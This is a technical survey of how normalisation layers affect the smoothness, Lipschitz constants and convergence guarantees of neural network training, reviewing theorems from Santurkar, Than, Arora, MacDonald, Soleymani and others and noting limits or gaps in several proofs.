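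The appendix to *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* extends the first theorem to the weights. Let X be the matrix of the layer's inputs for the whole batch, and let λ be its largest singular value. The squared norm of the gradient with respect to one feature's weights is then at most λ²‖g‖². Bounded activations limit λ, which is at most √(dm) if X consists of d batch-normalised features with gains of 1 and no biases.

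Using a VGG-like network on CIFAR-10, Santurkar and colleagues computed the gradient at each training step, moved the weights along it and measured how much the gradient changed. They divided the change by the distance moved and recorded the largest ratio, which is an estimate of L along one line. The ratio was consistently lower with batch normalisation. The change in the gradient itself differed by nearly a factor of 100 between the networks with and without batch normalisation, especially early in training. Moving the weights in random directions gave similar results.

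Bounding the variance was not essential for this effect. When Santurkar and colleagues divided activations by other measures of size, such as one based on absolute values, the loss became about as smooth and the networks trained about as well.

In a later check, *PyHessian* (2019) moved the weights of a 32-layer residual network along the two directions in which its loss on CIFAR-100 curved most. The loss was sharper without batch normalisation. This supports Santurkar and colleagues for this network, but it doesn't settle the question for shallower ones.

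Such measurements help explain why normalised networks can be trained with larger steps. They can't establish the smoothness constant L in a convergence theorem, because they are taken only at particular weights and along particular directions.

### Exponential smoothing from many layers

Than extended the analysis from one normalisation to many. Consider a chain of D layers, each with a weight matrix, a normalisation and a nonlinearity with Lipschitz constant at most 1. Let sᵢ be the largest singular value of the i-th weight matrix and 1/σᵢ the Lipschitz constant of the i-th normalisation. For layer normalisation, σᵢ is at least the smallest value of √(v + ε) over the inputs considered. The network's Lipschitz constant with respect to its input is then at most

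(s₁/σ₁) × (s₂/σ₂) × … × (s_D/σ_D).

Without normalisation, the bound is s₁ × s₂ × … × s_D. If σᵢ is 3 in each of ten layers, normalisation lowers the bound by a factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Than proves a similar bound for the sensitivity to one layer's weights, which contains the largest norm of that layer's input and includes only the normalisations from that layer onwards.

Than then uses convergence theorems in which the number of gradient evaluations is proportional to the Lipschitz constant of the loss instead of the smoothness constant L. In the example with ten layers, the guarantee for the first layer's weights needs 59,049 times fewer evaluations than without normalisation. In this sense, Than finds that normalisation smooths the loss exponentially in the number of layers. The factor of 59,049 comes from comparing two upper bounds, so it doesn't prove that training speeds up by that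 much.

The published bound for batch normalisation is looser than necessary because Than takes 1/σᵢ to be the norm of the vector of 1/√(v + ε) over all features. With 512 features of equal variance, this norm is below 1 only if their standard deviation exceeds 22.6. But with fixed statistics, batch normalisation multiplies each feature separately, so its Lipschitz constant is only the largest entry of that vector. A standard deviation above 1 is enough to bring this constant below 1.

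### Whether variances are large enough

Than measured variances in an 18-layer residual network and a ten-layer ReLU network during training on CIFAR-10. The variances were small at initialisation but rose far above 1 in several layers. In the residual network, the product of 1/σᵢ over 20 batch normalisations reached about 10⁻²⁵, which corresponds to a typical σᵢ of 18.

The weights grew as well, and the product of their norms reached about 10⁵⁰. Multiplying the two figures still gives 10²⁵, which is far too large for a useful guarantee. The theorem also covers only chains without residual connections, so the result doesn't bound the residual network's Lipschitz constant.

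Large variances come partly from large weights. Doubling a weight matrix doubles the standard deviation of its output, so sᵢ/σᵢ stays the same if the stabiliser is negligible. If a layer's inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the standard deviation of each output feature is the length of its weight vector. The matrix's largest singular value is at least as large as any of these lengths, so sᵢ/σᵢ is at least 1. In this case, normalisation cancels the growth of the weights but cannot make the bound shrink from layer to layer. Shrinking the bound requires correlated inputs, which can give an output feature a larger standard deviation than the length of its weight vector.

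The condition can fail at the start of training. In the fully connected ReLU networks that Yang and colleagues analysed, the input to each batch normalisation has a standard deviation of about 0.83 when the weights have variance 2/n. The product of 1/σᵢ over 20 layers is then about 46, so the normalisations raise the bound. The condition does hold at initialisation in De and Smith's residual networks, because the variance of the residual stream is about k after k blocks, but Than's theorem doesn't cover these networks.

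Small variances can also persist in trained networks. The layer with a running variance of 0.00019 in Singh's reproduction has a 1/σᵢ of about 72. For layer normalisation, the condition cannot hold for every input vector, because a vector with equal coordinates has zero variance, which makes 1/σᵢ equal to 1/√ε. A useful bound must therefore exclude such vectors.

Than also leaves out the gain and bias. A gain of γ changes the factor 1/σᵢ to γ/σᵢ, so training can undo the reduction by raising γ to σᵢ.

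### Treating batch statistics as constants

Than treats the mean and variance in batch normalisation as fixed numbers. This matches a trained network that uses running statistics, and Than justifies the assumption for studying how well a trained network generalises. But the convergence result is about training, when the mean and variance change with the weights.

Fixed statistics do not understate the layer's sensitivity to its input at any single point, because the bound of 1/σ also holds with batch statistics. With batch statistics, however, σ changes with the weights. Halving the weight matrix in front of a batch normalisation halves σ and doubles 1/σ, so a proof has to use the smallest σ in the region of weights it covers. If that region includes zero weights, the smallest σ is √ε.

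Fixed statistics also make batch normalisation an affine map, which has no curvature (q = 0). In the ten-layer example above, setting q to zero while keeping the cap would lower L₁₀ from 1.6 million to about 17,000. Than's theorem uses the Lipschitz constant of the loss, so it doesn't need q and doesn't bound the smoothness constant L.

The cap on activations also disappears, as it does at inference, so the input norm in Than's bound on sensitivity to the weights can again grow from layer to layer. Layer normalisation avoids this problem because it computes its statistics separately for each example.

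If every weight matrix has a largest singular value of at most 1, Than's bound can grow with depth only where σᵢ is below 1. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* proves that the Lipschitz constants of batch-normalised networks can grow exponentially under the same limit on the weights.

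## Convergence theorems for networks with normalisation

A convergence proof needs good constants only for the weights that gradient descent visits. The best-known proofs for deep networks leave out normalisation and use width instead. In a very wide network, the weights stay so close to their starting values during training that the activations and the curvature hardly change.

### Convergence by width

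Du, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, track the network's errors on the n training examples instead of its weights. Let r be the vector of these errors, so the loss is ½‖r‖². With very small steps, r changes at the rate −Kr. The tangent kernel K is the n × n matrix whose entry for two examples is the inner product of the gradients of their predictions with respect to all the weights. The squared norm of the loss gradient is rᵀKr. If the smallest eigenvalue of K stays above some λ > 0, this squared norm is at least λ‖r‖², or 2λ times the loss. This is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality with μ = λ, so the loss falls to zero at a linear rate.

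K stays nearly constant when the network is wide. In a network with one hidden layer of m neurons, suppose each neuron's output is multiplied by +1 or −1, and the sum is divided by √m. To change the result by about 1, each neuron's weights need to move by only about 1/√m, because m changes of that size add up to √m, which is then divided by √m. With 10,000 neurons, each neuron's weights move by about 0.01.

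In deep networks, a small change in an early layer can grow as it passes through later ones. Du and colleagues therefore need a width exponential in the depth D for plain chains of layers. For residual networks, they multiply each block's output by a small constant divided by D, which bounds the total growth, so a polynomial width is enough. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song proved at about the same time that a polynomial width is enough for both architectures. The table leaves out constants and data-dependent factors, and ε is the target loss.

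| Proof | Architecture | Width | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Plain chain | n⁴ × 2^O(D) | n² × 2^O(D) × log(1/ε) |
| Du and colleagues | Residual | n⁴D² | n² × log(1/ε) |
| Allen-Zhu, Li and Song | Both | n³⁰D³⁰ × log²(1/ε) | n⁶D² × log(1/ε) |

The two proofs make different assumptions about the data and the nonlinearity, so Du and colleagues warn against comparing the figures directly. Both figures are impractically large. With 1,000 examples and 50 layers, n⁴D² is 2.5 × 10¹⁵ and n³⁰D³⁰ is about 10¹⁴¹. A network that stays this close to its initial weights behaves almost like a linear model, so the proofs give little insight into how networks learn new features.

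*Convergence and Regularization Properties of Gradient Descent for Deep Residual Networks* (Cont, Rossier and Xu, 2023) relies on great depth instead of great width. Its networks have a fixed width and no normalisation, and each block's output is multiplied by 1/√D, as in the work of Noci and colleagues. If the weights are also of order 1/√D, the activations stay bounded at every depth, not just on average. Reaching a loss of ε takes a depth proportional to 1/ε and a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε).

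However, the theorem is local. The inputs must be almost orthogonal, and with N examples and width d, the initial loss must be below about 3 × 10⁻⁸/(N²d). For ten examples and width 100, that is 3 × 10⁻¹², whereas predicting zero for every example would give a loss of 0.5.

### Batch normalisation in shallow models

Kohler, Daneshmand and colleagues (2018), in *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization*, proved some of the first convergence rates with normalisation. They use the mean and variance of the whole data distribution instead of a batch. If the inputs have mean zero and covariance matrix S, a normalised neuron with weights w and gain g computes

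g(w·x)/√(wᵀSw)

before its nonlinearity. Batch normalisation then amounts to a change of variables, in which w sets the direction of the neuron's weights and g their length.

For least-squares regression, the gap to the lowest loss shrinks by a factor of (1 − μ/L)² per step, where μ and L are here the smallest and largest eigenvalues of S. Ordinary gradient descent has a rate of the same order, so the change of variables doesn't slow convergence even though it makes the problem non-convex.

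When a single neuron learns to separate two classes and the data are Gaussian, all stationary points lie on one line through the origin, whichever smooth loss is used. An algorithm can therefore search for the direction by gradient descent and for the length by a one-dimensional search. It reaches a gradient of norm ε in a number of steps proportional to log²(1/ε), whereas the general bound for gradient descent is proportional to 1/ε². For ε = 0.001, these are about 48 and a million, ignoring constant factors.

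Kohler and colleagues prove a similar rate for a network with one hidden layer of tanh neurons and fixed output weights. The algorithm trains the neurons one after another, and the proof assumes that each reaches an exact stationary point before training moves to the next. All these guarantees for classification concern stationary points, which may not be global minima.

The algorithm also differs from ordinary training because it adapts its step size and searches for the best gain at every step. In experiments, plain batch normalisation with a fixed step size performed about as well as gradient descent without normalisation, so the change of variables alone was not enough to speed up training.

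### Any fixed step size for scale-invariant weights

*Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (Arora, Li and Lyu, 2018) covers networks of any depth. The proof uses scale invariance, which makes gradients perpendicular to the weights and smaller as the weights grow. Gradient descent approaches a stationary point with any fixed step size for the scale-invariant weights, provided the other parameters, such as gains and biases, have a well-chosen step size.

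The gradient norm falls as T^(−1/2) over T steps, the same rate as with a well-tuned step size. With gradients from random batches, it falls as T^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors. Making the gradient ten times smaller takes 100 times as many steps in the first case and about 10,000 times as many in the second. Lengthening a scale-invariant weight vector shrinks its gradient, so the theorem measures the gradient after rescaling every such vector to length 1.

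For example, suppose the curvature of the loss with respect to a single weight vector w is at most L when w has length 1. At other lengths it is at most L/‖w‖², so a step of size η is guaranteed to lower the loss once ‖w‖² reaches ηL. With η = 0.3 and L = 100, this happens at a squared length of 30. Before that, steps may overshoot, but each one also lengthens w. If w never gets that long, its gradients must be shrinking, because persistently large gradients would have lengthened it enough.

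Once ‖w‖ exceeds that length, each step lowers the loss by at least η‖∇f(w)‖²/2 and raises the squared length by η²‖∇f(w)‖². The squared length therefore grows by at most 2η times the decrease in loss. If the loss is still 2 above its lower bound, the squared length can grow by at most another 1.2. The effective step size, η/‖w‖², therefore levels off above zero.

The theorem requires smooth nonlinearities, which excludes ReLU. It also requires a stabiliser that grows with the weights, because a constant one breaks scale invariance. The updates apply no weight decay to the scale-invariant weights.

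The smoothness constants are a larger problem. Arora and colleagues note that for a deep batch-normalised network, the bound on these constants can be as large as the width raised to a power proportional to the depth. They call their result for such networks "rather conceptual". Scale invariance makes it possible to choose the step size without knowing the constants, but the guaranteed number of steps still depends on them.

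### Normalising weights instead of activations

Several later theorems avoid activation statistics and use weight normalisation, which Salimans and Kingma introduced in 2016. It writes each neuron's weight vector as

w = gv/‖v‖,

and trains the length g and the vector v separately. This is the change of variables that Kohler and colleagues studied, with the identity matrix in place of S.

Weight normalisation limits how much a layer can enlarge its input, while batch and layer normalisation fix the size of the output. Even when every weight vector has length 1, a layer of m neurons can lengthen its input by a factor of up to √m, and this growth can compound across layers unless the network also divides by √m.

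*Optimization Theory for ReLU Neural Networks Trained with Normalization Layers* (Dukler, Gu and Montúfar, 2020) proves that a weight-normalised ReLU network with one hidden layer reaches zero training loss at a linear rate. The proof uses a squared-error loss and fixed output weights. The inputs must have norm at most 1, and no two may be parallel.

Weight normalisation splits the tangent kernel into two parts:

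K = V/α² + G.

V comes from changes in the neurons' directions and G from changes in their lengths. The number α is the standard deviation of the entries of v at initialisation. It controls how fast the directions change during training compared with the lengths, but it doesn't affect the initial network because g compensates for it. At α = 1, the initial kernel is the same as without normalisation.

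For α up to 1, the required width is proportional to n⁴ log n, apart from a factor that depends on the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting form of V. With a suitably large α, it falls to n² log n, apart from a similar factor for G. Earlier proofs for the same network without normalisation needed n⁶. For 1,000 examples, n⁴ is 10¹², n² is 10⁶ and n⁶ is 10¹⁸.

The drawback of this saving is that, with a large α, the directions hardly move and the network's output is linear in the lengths, so training comes close to fitting a linear model to random features. A small α speeds up the learning of directions but also requires a smaller step size, and the two effects largely cancel.

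*Optimization and Generalization Guarantees for Weight Normalization* (Cisneros-Velarde, Chen and colleagues, 2024) covers deep networks with smooth nonlinearities. Normalisation gives every hidden weight vector length 1, and each layer divides by √m, where m is the layer width, so no hidden layer can enlarge a change in its input. The network's Lipschitz constant with respect to the input is therefore at most the norm of its output weights, at any depth.

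The curvature of the output with respect to the weights is also under control. For nonlinearities that map zero to zero, such as tanh, it is at most proportional to

D³/(√m × min(w, w²)),

where w is the length of the shortest hidden weight vector before normalisation. This bound is polynomial in depth and holds for all non-zero hidden weights, as long as the output weights stay within a fixed distance of their starting point. Batch normalisation gives no comparable bound.

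Although the bound prevents the signal from exploding, it does not prevent it from vanishing, because dividing by √m also weakens the signal. If the weight vectors point in random directions, a layer of width m with m input features shrinks the norm by a factor of about √m. At width 1,024 this factor is 32, so after ten such layers only about 10⁻¹⁵ of the original norm remains.

Under the convergence theorem, each step multiplies the gap to the lowest loss by a factor below 1, provided that the ratio of the squared gradient to the loss stays above a threshold. This threshold is lower for wide networks and long weight vectors. Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues don't prove that the ratio stays above it during training. They trained networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and found that the shortest weight vector kept nearly the same length. On CIFAR-10, the ratio fell late in training,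 as progress slowed.

Some convergence proofs for networks with normalisation conclude that training converges because each step multiplies the gap between the loss and its minimum by a factor below 1. That condition is not sufficient. If the factors are 1 − 1/k² for k = 2, 3, 4 and so on (¾, 8/9, 15/16, ...), their product tends to ½, so the gap never falls below half its initial size. A complete proof must also show that the factors don't approach 1 too quickly.

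### Global convergence from any starting point

MacDonald, Valmadre and colleagues (2022) prove in *On skip connections and normalisation layers in deep optimisation* that gradient descent with a small enough fixed step size reaches a global minimum from any initial weights, for any continuously differentiable convex cost. The network can have any width, but it must have a special form.

The first layer replaces each weight w with w/√(ε + w²), which lies between −1 and 1. Every later layer is a residual block no wider than the layer before it, with a skip connection that preserves lengths. The block's other branch consists of normalised weight matrices and nonlinearities with slope at most 1. A scaling factor keeps the norm of this branch's Jacobian at most 1 − δ for some positive δ.

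Normalised weights give the loss a finite smoothness constant over the entire space of parameters. The function w/√(ε + w²) has slope

ε/(ε + w²)^(3/2),

which never exceeds 1/√ε, and its second derivative never exceeds 0.86/ε in size. Each layer therefore has bounded weights that respond to the parameters with bounded slope and curvature, and so does the whole chain. In the network of 50 single-weight layers, the curvature had no upper limit because the product of the weights had none. With this normalisation, the product never exceeds 1. One constant β then covers all parameters, and any step size below 2/β lowers the loss at every step.

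Batch normalisation meets the same requirement only if the covariance matrix of the layer's input is non-degenerate, meaning that the input varies in every direction. Suppose two input features are equal in every example, and a neuron gives them weights a and −a. Its output is zero for every example whatever a is, so the variance is zero and the layer divides by √ε. But a small change in one of the two features in one example changes the normalised output by roughly a/√ε times as much, and this factor grows without limit as a increases.

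MacDonald and colleagues describe non-degenerate data as generic, which would mean that batch normalisation qualifies with high probability at random initialisation. But the data can be non-degenerate only when there are more examples than features, because the covariance matrix of N examples has rank at most N − 1. For example, a fully connected layer with 512 input features and a batch of 128 never qualifies.

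Skip connections keep the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel positive. The kernel is a sum of contributions from all the layers, none of which can be negative, so a positive contribution from the first layer is enough. A change in the first layer's weights passes through the Jacobians of all later blocks. Each Jacobian is the sum of a skip connection matrix whose singular values all equal 1 and a branch matrix of norm at most 1 − δ. The sum can't shrink any vector to less than δ times its length, so no later block can erase the change. Without the skip connection, a block's Jacobian could have a singular value of zero.

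The first layer itself must be able to change the predictions for all the examples independently. This requires linearly independent inputs, so there can't be more examples than input dimensions. It also requires every normalised weight to have a positive slope. This condition always holds, but the slope falls towards zero as the weight grows. For ε = 1, the slope is 1 at w = 0 and about 0.001 at w = 10.

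The kernel's smallest eigenvalue is therefore positive everywhere but has no positive lower limit. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz constant becomes a sequence μₜ that changes from step to step, and the remaining gap after T steps is at most the initial gap times

(1 − cμ₁)(1 − cμ₂)…(1 − cμ_T),

where c depends on the step size and β. The product goes to zero if the sum of the μₜ is infinite. If the first layer's weights stay bounded during training, so does the slope from below, and convergence is linear.

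If the weights grow without limit, the proof has to show that μₜ shrinks slowly enough. The gradient for a weight of size w is at most proportional to the slope, which is about 1/w³. Even if every step pushes in the same direction, w grows no faster than t^(1/4), so the slope shrinks no faster than t^(−3/4). The published proof takes μₜ to be proportional to the slope, and the sum of t^(−3/4) is infinite, so the gap would go to zero.

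This last step appears to contain an error. The smallest eigenvalue of the kernel is the square of a singular value, so its lower bound contains the squared slope, which shrinks as t^(−3/2). The sum of these terms is finite, so the printed argument does not settle whether the gap closes. The bounded case is unaffected, but the unbounded case matters most for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, which approaches its lowest value as the network's outputs go to infinity. MacDonald and colleagues present convergence for this loss as their main advance. Even if the theorem holds there, the network's bounded weights keep its outputs bounded, so the lowest loss it can reach is above zero.

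The paper also lists other limits of the theorem. Practical problems usually have more examples than input dimensions. For example, MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 of 3,072 values. The worst-case β leads to step sizes much smaller than those used in practice. The guaranteed rate can also be very slow in deep networks. With δ = 0.5 and ten blocks, the lower bound on the kernel's smallest eigenvalue contains a factor of 0.5²⁰, or about one millionth.

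MacDonald and colleagues used the theory to modify standard residual networks. Some skip connections in these networks contain a small random convolution instead of passing the signal on directly. They added a fixed averaging operation to these connections, which should raise the singular values of the Jacobians. In a small test on 32 MNIST images, the mean singular value rose from 2.36 without skip connections to 2.91 with ordinary ones and 3.17 with the modified ones. The loss fell fastest with the modified connections and slowest without any. In a 50-layer network on ImageNet, the modification lowered the final training loss from 0.920 to 0.895 at a step size of 0.1. But at a step size of 0.2, the modified network failed to converge, while the original trained in some runs.

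### Convergence proofs for transformers

Recent work extends convergence proofs to transformers, though not always with layer normalisation. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent on Learning Transformers with Residual Connections* (2025) proves that gradient descent converges at a linear rate, under suitable initialisation, for a single-layer transformer with one attention head, a feedforward network and residual connections. The paper does not list layer normalisation among the model's components. The rate depends on the smallest and largest singular values of the attention layer's output matrix, and the residual connection helps to keep these in a safe range.

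*Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) also proves a linear convergence rate for a single layer that learns to fit a classifier to labelled examples in its input. "Normalized" in the title refers to the gradient step the trained layer performs, not to layer normalisation. The proof establishes a Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality for this task, although the loss is non-convex and can't reach zero.

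*Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (2026) studies a one-layer attention model that learns one step of the power method. This method finds a matrix's leading eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and dividing the result by its length. With layer normalisation, gradient descent brings the model's expected loss as close to zero as desired in a finite number of steps, which the paper contrasts with the same model without it. Layer normalisation probably helps because it supplies the division by length that the task requires. If so, the theorem shows that normalisation can help a model represent its target, which is a different benefit from improving the constants of a general proof.

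*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures Beyond the NTK* (Wang, 2026) covers pre-norm transformers with many layers, including their layer normalisation. For almost every initialisation, gradient descent approaches the neighbourhood of a stationary point. The theorem requires a condition on the width, but the weights don't have to stay near their starting values.

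Wang bounds smoothness by a polynomial in the norms of the weight matrices instead of a fixed constant. Sums, products and compositions of functions with such a bound also have one, so checking each component is enough. Softmax, tanh and GELU have such a bound, as do layer normalisation and batch normalisation if they include a stabiliser. ReLU is excluded because the proof requires functions that equal their power series near every point.

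The polynomial gives a finite constant only while the weights stay bounded. To ensure this, Wang assumes that near a stationary point θ*, wherever the gradient isn't already tiny,

∇f(θ)·(θ − θ*) ≥ −ρ‖∇f(θ)‖²

for some constant ρ. A gradient step of size η can then increase the squared distance to θ* by at most (2ηρ + η²)‖∇f(θ)‖². As long as each step lowers the loss in proportion to its squared gradient, the squared gradients have a finite sum, and so do these increases. Training therefore stays within a bounded region. The condition is mild, since Wang shows that functions with a continuous gradient satisfy it for some ρ, but a large ρ means a large region and a small guaranteed step size.

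With common random initialisations, the step size depends on the network's depth and narrowest dimensions rather than its largest width. Wang also proves that all stationary points outside a set of parameters with volume zero are global minima. Layer normalisation is one of many components the proof allows, so the theorem shows that convergence is compatible with layer normalisation, but not that layer normalisation causes it.

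### The theorems side by side

In the table, "linear" refers to the rate of convergence, and n is the number of training examples.

| Theorem | What is normalised | Depth | Key assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Nothing | Any | Width of order n⁴D² for residual networks | Zero training loss, linear |
| Cont and colleagues | Nothing | Large | Tiny initial loss, nearly orthogonal inputs | Loss below ε, linear |
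| Kohler and colleagues | Activations, with whole-population statistics | At most one hidden layer | Gaussian data and a modified algorithm for classification | Stationary point, linear |
| Arora and colleagues | Activations or weights | Any | Smooth loss, tuned step size for gains and biases | Stationary point, T^(−1/2) |
| Dukler and colleagues | Weights | One hidden layer | Width of order n² log n or more, no parallel inputs | Zero training loss, linear |
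| Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues | Weights | Any | Large enough gradient at every step | Smaller gap at each step, no total number of steps |
| MacDonald and colleagues | Weights | Any | Linearly independent inputs, skip connections | Global minimum from any start, with a gap in the proof if weights grow without limit |
| *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent on Learning Transformers with Residual Connections* | Nothing listed | One layer | Suitable initialisation | Linear convergence |
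| *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* | Activations | One layer | One specific task | Expected loss as close to zero as desired |
| Wang | Activations | Any | Smooth components, condition on width | Neighbourhood of a stationary point, from almost every start |

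## Bounded activations with exponential sensitivity

A network can keep all its activations at a fixed size and still turn a tiny change in its input into a large change in its output. One example is a 30-layer network that acts on vectors with two coordinates. Each layer multiplies its input by the matrix diag(1, 1/2), which keeps the first coordinate and halves the second, and then rescales the result to length 1.

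Each layer's matrix turns the input (0, 1) into (0, 1/2), and rescaling turns it back into (0, 1), so the network's output is also (0, 1). The input (2⁻³⁰, 1) differs from (0, 1) by about 10⁻⁹, but each layer doubles its first coordinate relative to the second. After 30 layers the two coordinates are equal and the output is (0.71, 0.71). The two outputs are 0.77 apart, about 820 million times the distance between the inputs, although no matrix has a norm above 1 and every layer's output has length 1.

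Without the rescaling, the difference would have stayed at 10⁻⁹ while both vectors shrank to about that size. Rescaling restores their length and also enlarges the difference. This rescaling is RMSNorm, apart from a constant factor. A stabiliser of 10⁻⁵ would hardly matter, because no layer shrinks a vector by more than half before normalising it.

Very few inputs are this sensitive. The network maps the unit circle onto itself exactly once, so it stretches arcs by a factor of 1 on average. It stretches them a billionfold at (0, 1) and (0, −1), but shrinks them in all but about one in 50,000 directions.

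### Batch normalisation with orthogonal weights

The illustration depends on a matrix that shrinks one direction more than another. Orthogonal matrices only rotate or reflect, and in a linear RMSNorm network they would not make sensitivity grow with depth. RMSNorm divides all of an example's features by the same number, so without nonlinearities the divisions in all the layers combine into one at the end. The whole network is then equivalent to one orthogonal matrix followed by one rescaling to length 1, which never moves two inputs of length 1 or more further apart, whatever the depth.

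Batch normalisation divides each feature by a different number, so its divisions don't combine in this way. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, November 2026) uses this to prove that, for every depth, there are orthogonal weights that make the network's Lipschitz constant with respect to its input at least exponential in the depth. The network takes a whole batch as input and has no activation functions. Each layer divides each feature by that feature's length over the batch, without subtracting the mean, so every layer's output has exactly the same norm.

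The proof compares two batches, each written as a matrix with one row per example and one column per feature. The first batch, X, has full rank, but its columns are nearly identical, so its smallest singular value q is tiny. Setting q to zero gives the second batch, Y, which is rank-deficient and lies at distance q from X.

The argument then follows both batches through the layers:

- Meterez and colleagues had shown that a random orthogonal matrix followed by batch normalisation brings a batch closer to perpendicular on average. Until the columns are nearly perpendicular, the average improvement is at least a fixed factor, so some orthogonal matrix achieves it. The proof picks such a matrix for every layer, and after D layers the columns of X are nearly perpendicular.
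- Y cannot follow. Neither an orthogonal matrix nor a division of the columns by non-zero numbers can raise a matrix's rank, so Y stays rank-deficient.
- A rank-deficient matrix differs from a full-rank one by at least the latter's smallest singular value. For X, this value is now bounded below by a constant, so the outputs are at least a constant distance apart.

Because X improves by a fixed factor per layer, q can be exponentially small in D at the start, and the ratio of output distance to input distance is exponentially large.

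An explicit case uses batches of two examples with two features, and weight matrices that each rotate by 30 degrees. Each layer then doubles the tangent of the angle between a batch's two columns. If the tangent starts at 2⁻³⁰ in one batch, its columns are 45 degrees apart after 30 layers. If the columns of a second batch start out identical, they stay identical. These batches start less than 10⁻⁹ apart and end at least 0.54 apart.

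This is consistent with the bound on gradients that Meterez and colleagues proved for similar networks, because their bound contains the isometry gap of the input batch, and in this construction the gap grows in proportion to the depth. Requiring linearly independent examples, or the non-degenerate covariance that MacDonald and colleagues assume, excludes Y but not X.

### From inputs to weights

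The result for weights follows from the same pair. Soleymani and colleagues fix the input batch to be the identity matrix and consider two networks that differ only in their first weight matrix, which is a multiple of X in one and the same multiple of Y in the other. Batch normalisation cancels the multiple, so they can choose it small enough to keep both matrices' norms at or below 1. The two networks then repeat the two computations above, so a change in the weights that is exponentially small in the depth changes the output by a constant amount. If the loss is the distance between the network's output and the output of one of these two networks, the loss also has an exponentially large Lipschitz constant.

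The paper also states this growth in terms of the number of weights. A layer with two features has four weights, so growth that is exponential in depth is also exponential in the number of weights. A wider network can contain the same construction, with the same growth per layer, if it leaves its other features unchanged. But a layer of width k has k² weights, so the growth rate per weight falls as 1/k². Adding width to a network of fixed depth does not increase this lower bound.

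### Stabilisers, ReLU and layer normalisation

The main proof omits the stabiliser, and without one a single layer can amplify a small difference without limit. If two features are nearly identical over the batch, a 45-degree rotation turns one of them into their tiny difference, which normalisation then scales up. The paper states that its conclusion still holds with a stabiliser but does not prove this separately. The example with 30-degree rotations supports the claim. If normalised features have mean square 1, no feature's mean square falls below 0.13 before the next normalisation. A stabiliser of 10⁻⁵ barely changes the result of normalising such features, so the growth in this example comes from depth rather than from any single layer.

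Subtracting the mean doesn't help either. Soleymani and colleagues choose their pair of batches so that the features already average zero, which requires at least one more example than features.

The result extends to ReLU networks if a fixed bias of 2 is added after normalisation. Normalised values are scaled to lie between −1 and 1, so the bias makes them all positive and ReLU leaves them unchanged. The next layer's mean subtraction then removes the bias. This proves that exponential growth is still possible with ReLUs, but the theorems don't cover networks in which ReLU sets values to zero, or networks with residual connections.

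Despite its general title, the paper has no theorem for layer normalisation. The opening illustration fills part of this gap. With layer normalisation, it works even when the weights are orthogonal, because subtracting the mean can shrink vectors. For example, with three features, every weight matrix can be a rotation by 60 degrees around the direction (1, −1, 0). The rotation leaves that direction unchanged and turns (1, 1, −2) by 60 degrees towards or away from (1, 1, 1). Subtracting the mean then removes the component along (1, 1, 1), leaving a vector half the original length. On vectors with mean zero, each layer therefore acts exactly like diag(1, 1/2) followed by rescaling.

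### Constructed pairs, random pairs and noisy images

Soleymani and colleagues checked the case of two features numerically. At each layer they tried a grid of rotation angles and kept the one that brought the columns closest to perpendicular. The ratio of output distance to input distance grew exponentially with depth for the constructed pair, and also when they rotated both batches at random. For random nearby pairs, the median and 95th percentile of the ratio stayed nearly flat.

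The contrast between constructed and random pairs fits the opening illustration, where almost all directions are insensitive. The growth curve is weaker evidence about depth. With two features and no stabiliser, the best angle is 45 degrees, at which a single layer produces all the growth. Some of the measured growth may reflect the proof's construction, which starts deeper networks with closer pairs.

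The theory also shows how to fool a linear classifier that reads the constructed network's output. An exponentially small change to the input can flip a decision that had a constant margin, by turning a rank-deficient input into a full-rank one. An image's pixel matrix is close to low-rank, so the researchers predicted that noise would do more harm if it added new directions to this matrix.

They tested this on a batch-normalised 56-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, using four kinds of noise with the same total energy. The first kind changed only the image's singular values, which keeps the noise within the image's row and column subspaces. The other three added independent noise to every pixel, one random number to each row, or one random number to each column. The first kind was substantially less harmful than the others. Small batch-normalised networks trained on MNIST and on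 Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, showed a similar pattern. Compared with matching networks without normalisation, they often stayed accurate at low noise levels but lost accuracy more abruptly as noise increased.

These results agree with the prediction but do not isolate its cause. The matrix is a batch of examples in the theorem but a single image in the experiment. Trained networks also normally use running statistics, so their normalisation no longer responds to the input. A further doubt is that row and column noise did more damage than noise within the subspace, even though it often left the images' effective rank unchanged or lowered it. Any classifier, with or without normalisation, may also find it easier to tolerate noise that only strengthens or weakens patterns already in an image.

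### Guarantees that depend on the Lipschitz constant

With ReLU, the network's gradient jumps, so no finite smoothness constant exists. Convergence theorems for such functions instead use the Lipschitz constant of the loss (Λ) and a weaker stationarity condition that Goldstein introduced in 1977. A point is (δ, ε)-Goldstein stationary if some weighted average of the gradients within distance δ has norm at most ε. Averaging helps because the gradient can stay large near a minimum. For example, |x| has slope 1 at x = 0.01, but the points within δ = 0.1 include some with slope −1, so a weighted average of the slopes can be zero.

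Known algorithms find such points in a number of steps that is polynomial in Λ and doesn't depend on the number of weights. Soleymani and colleagues object that for normalised networks Λ can itself be exponential in the depth. The guarantee still holds, but the number of steps it allows may be too large for it to be useful. Training may take far fewer steps in practice, since the large constant may occur only at weights that training never reaches.

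They also argue that, in general, no algorithm can succeed in a number of steps that is polynomial in the dimension and only logarithmic in Λ. They cite a 2022 lower bound by Kornowski and Shamir, which implies that some functions require about Λ²/ε² steps. The bound doesn't support their claim, because these functions have about (Λ/ε)⁶ dimensions. Λ²/ε² is therefore only about the cube root of the dimension, which is consistent with a number of steps polynomial in the dimension. For Λ = 2³⁰ and ε = 0.01, the hard functions have roughly 10⁶⁶ dimensions, while a 30-layer network with two features per layer has 120 weights. The bound does rule out a number of steps that is independent of dimension and only logarithmic in Λ.

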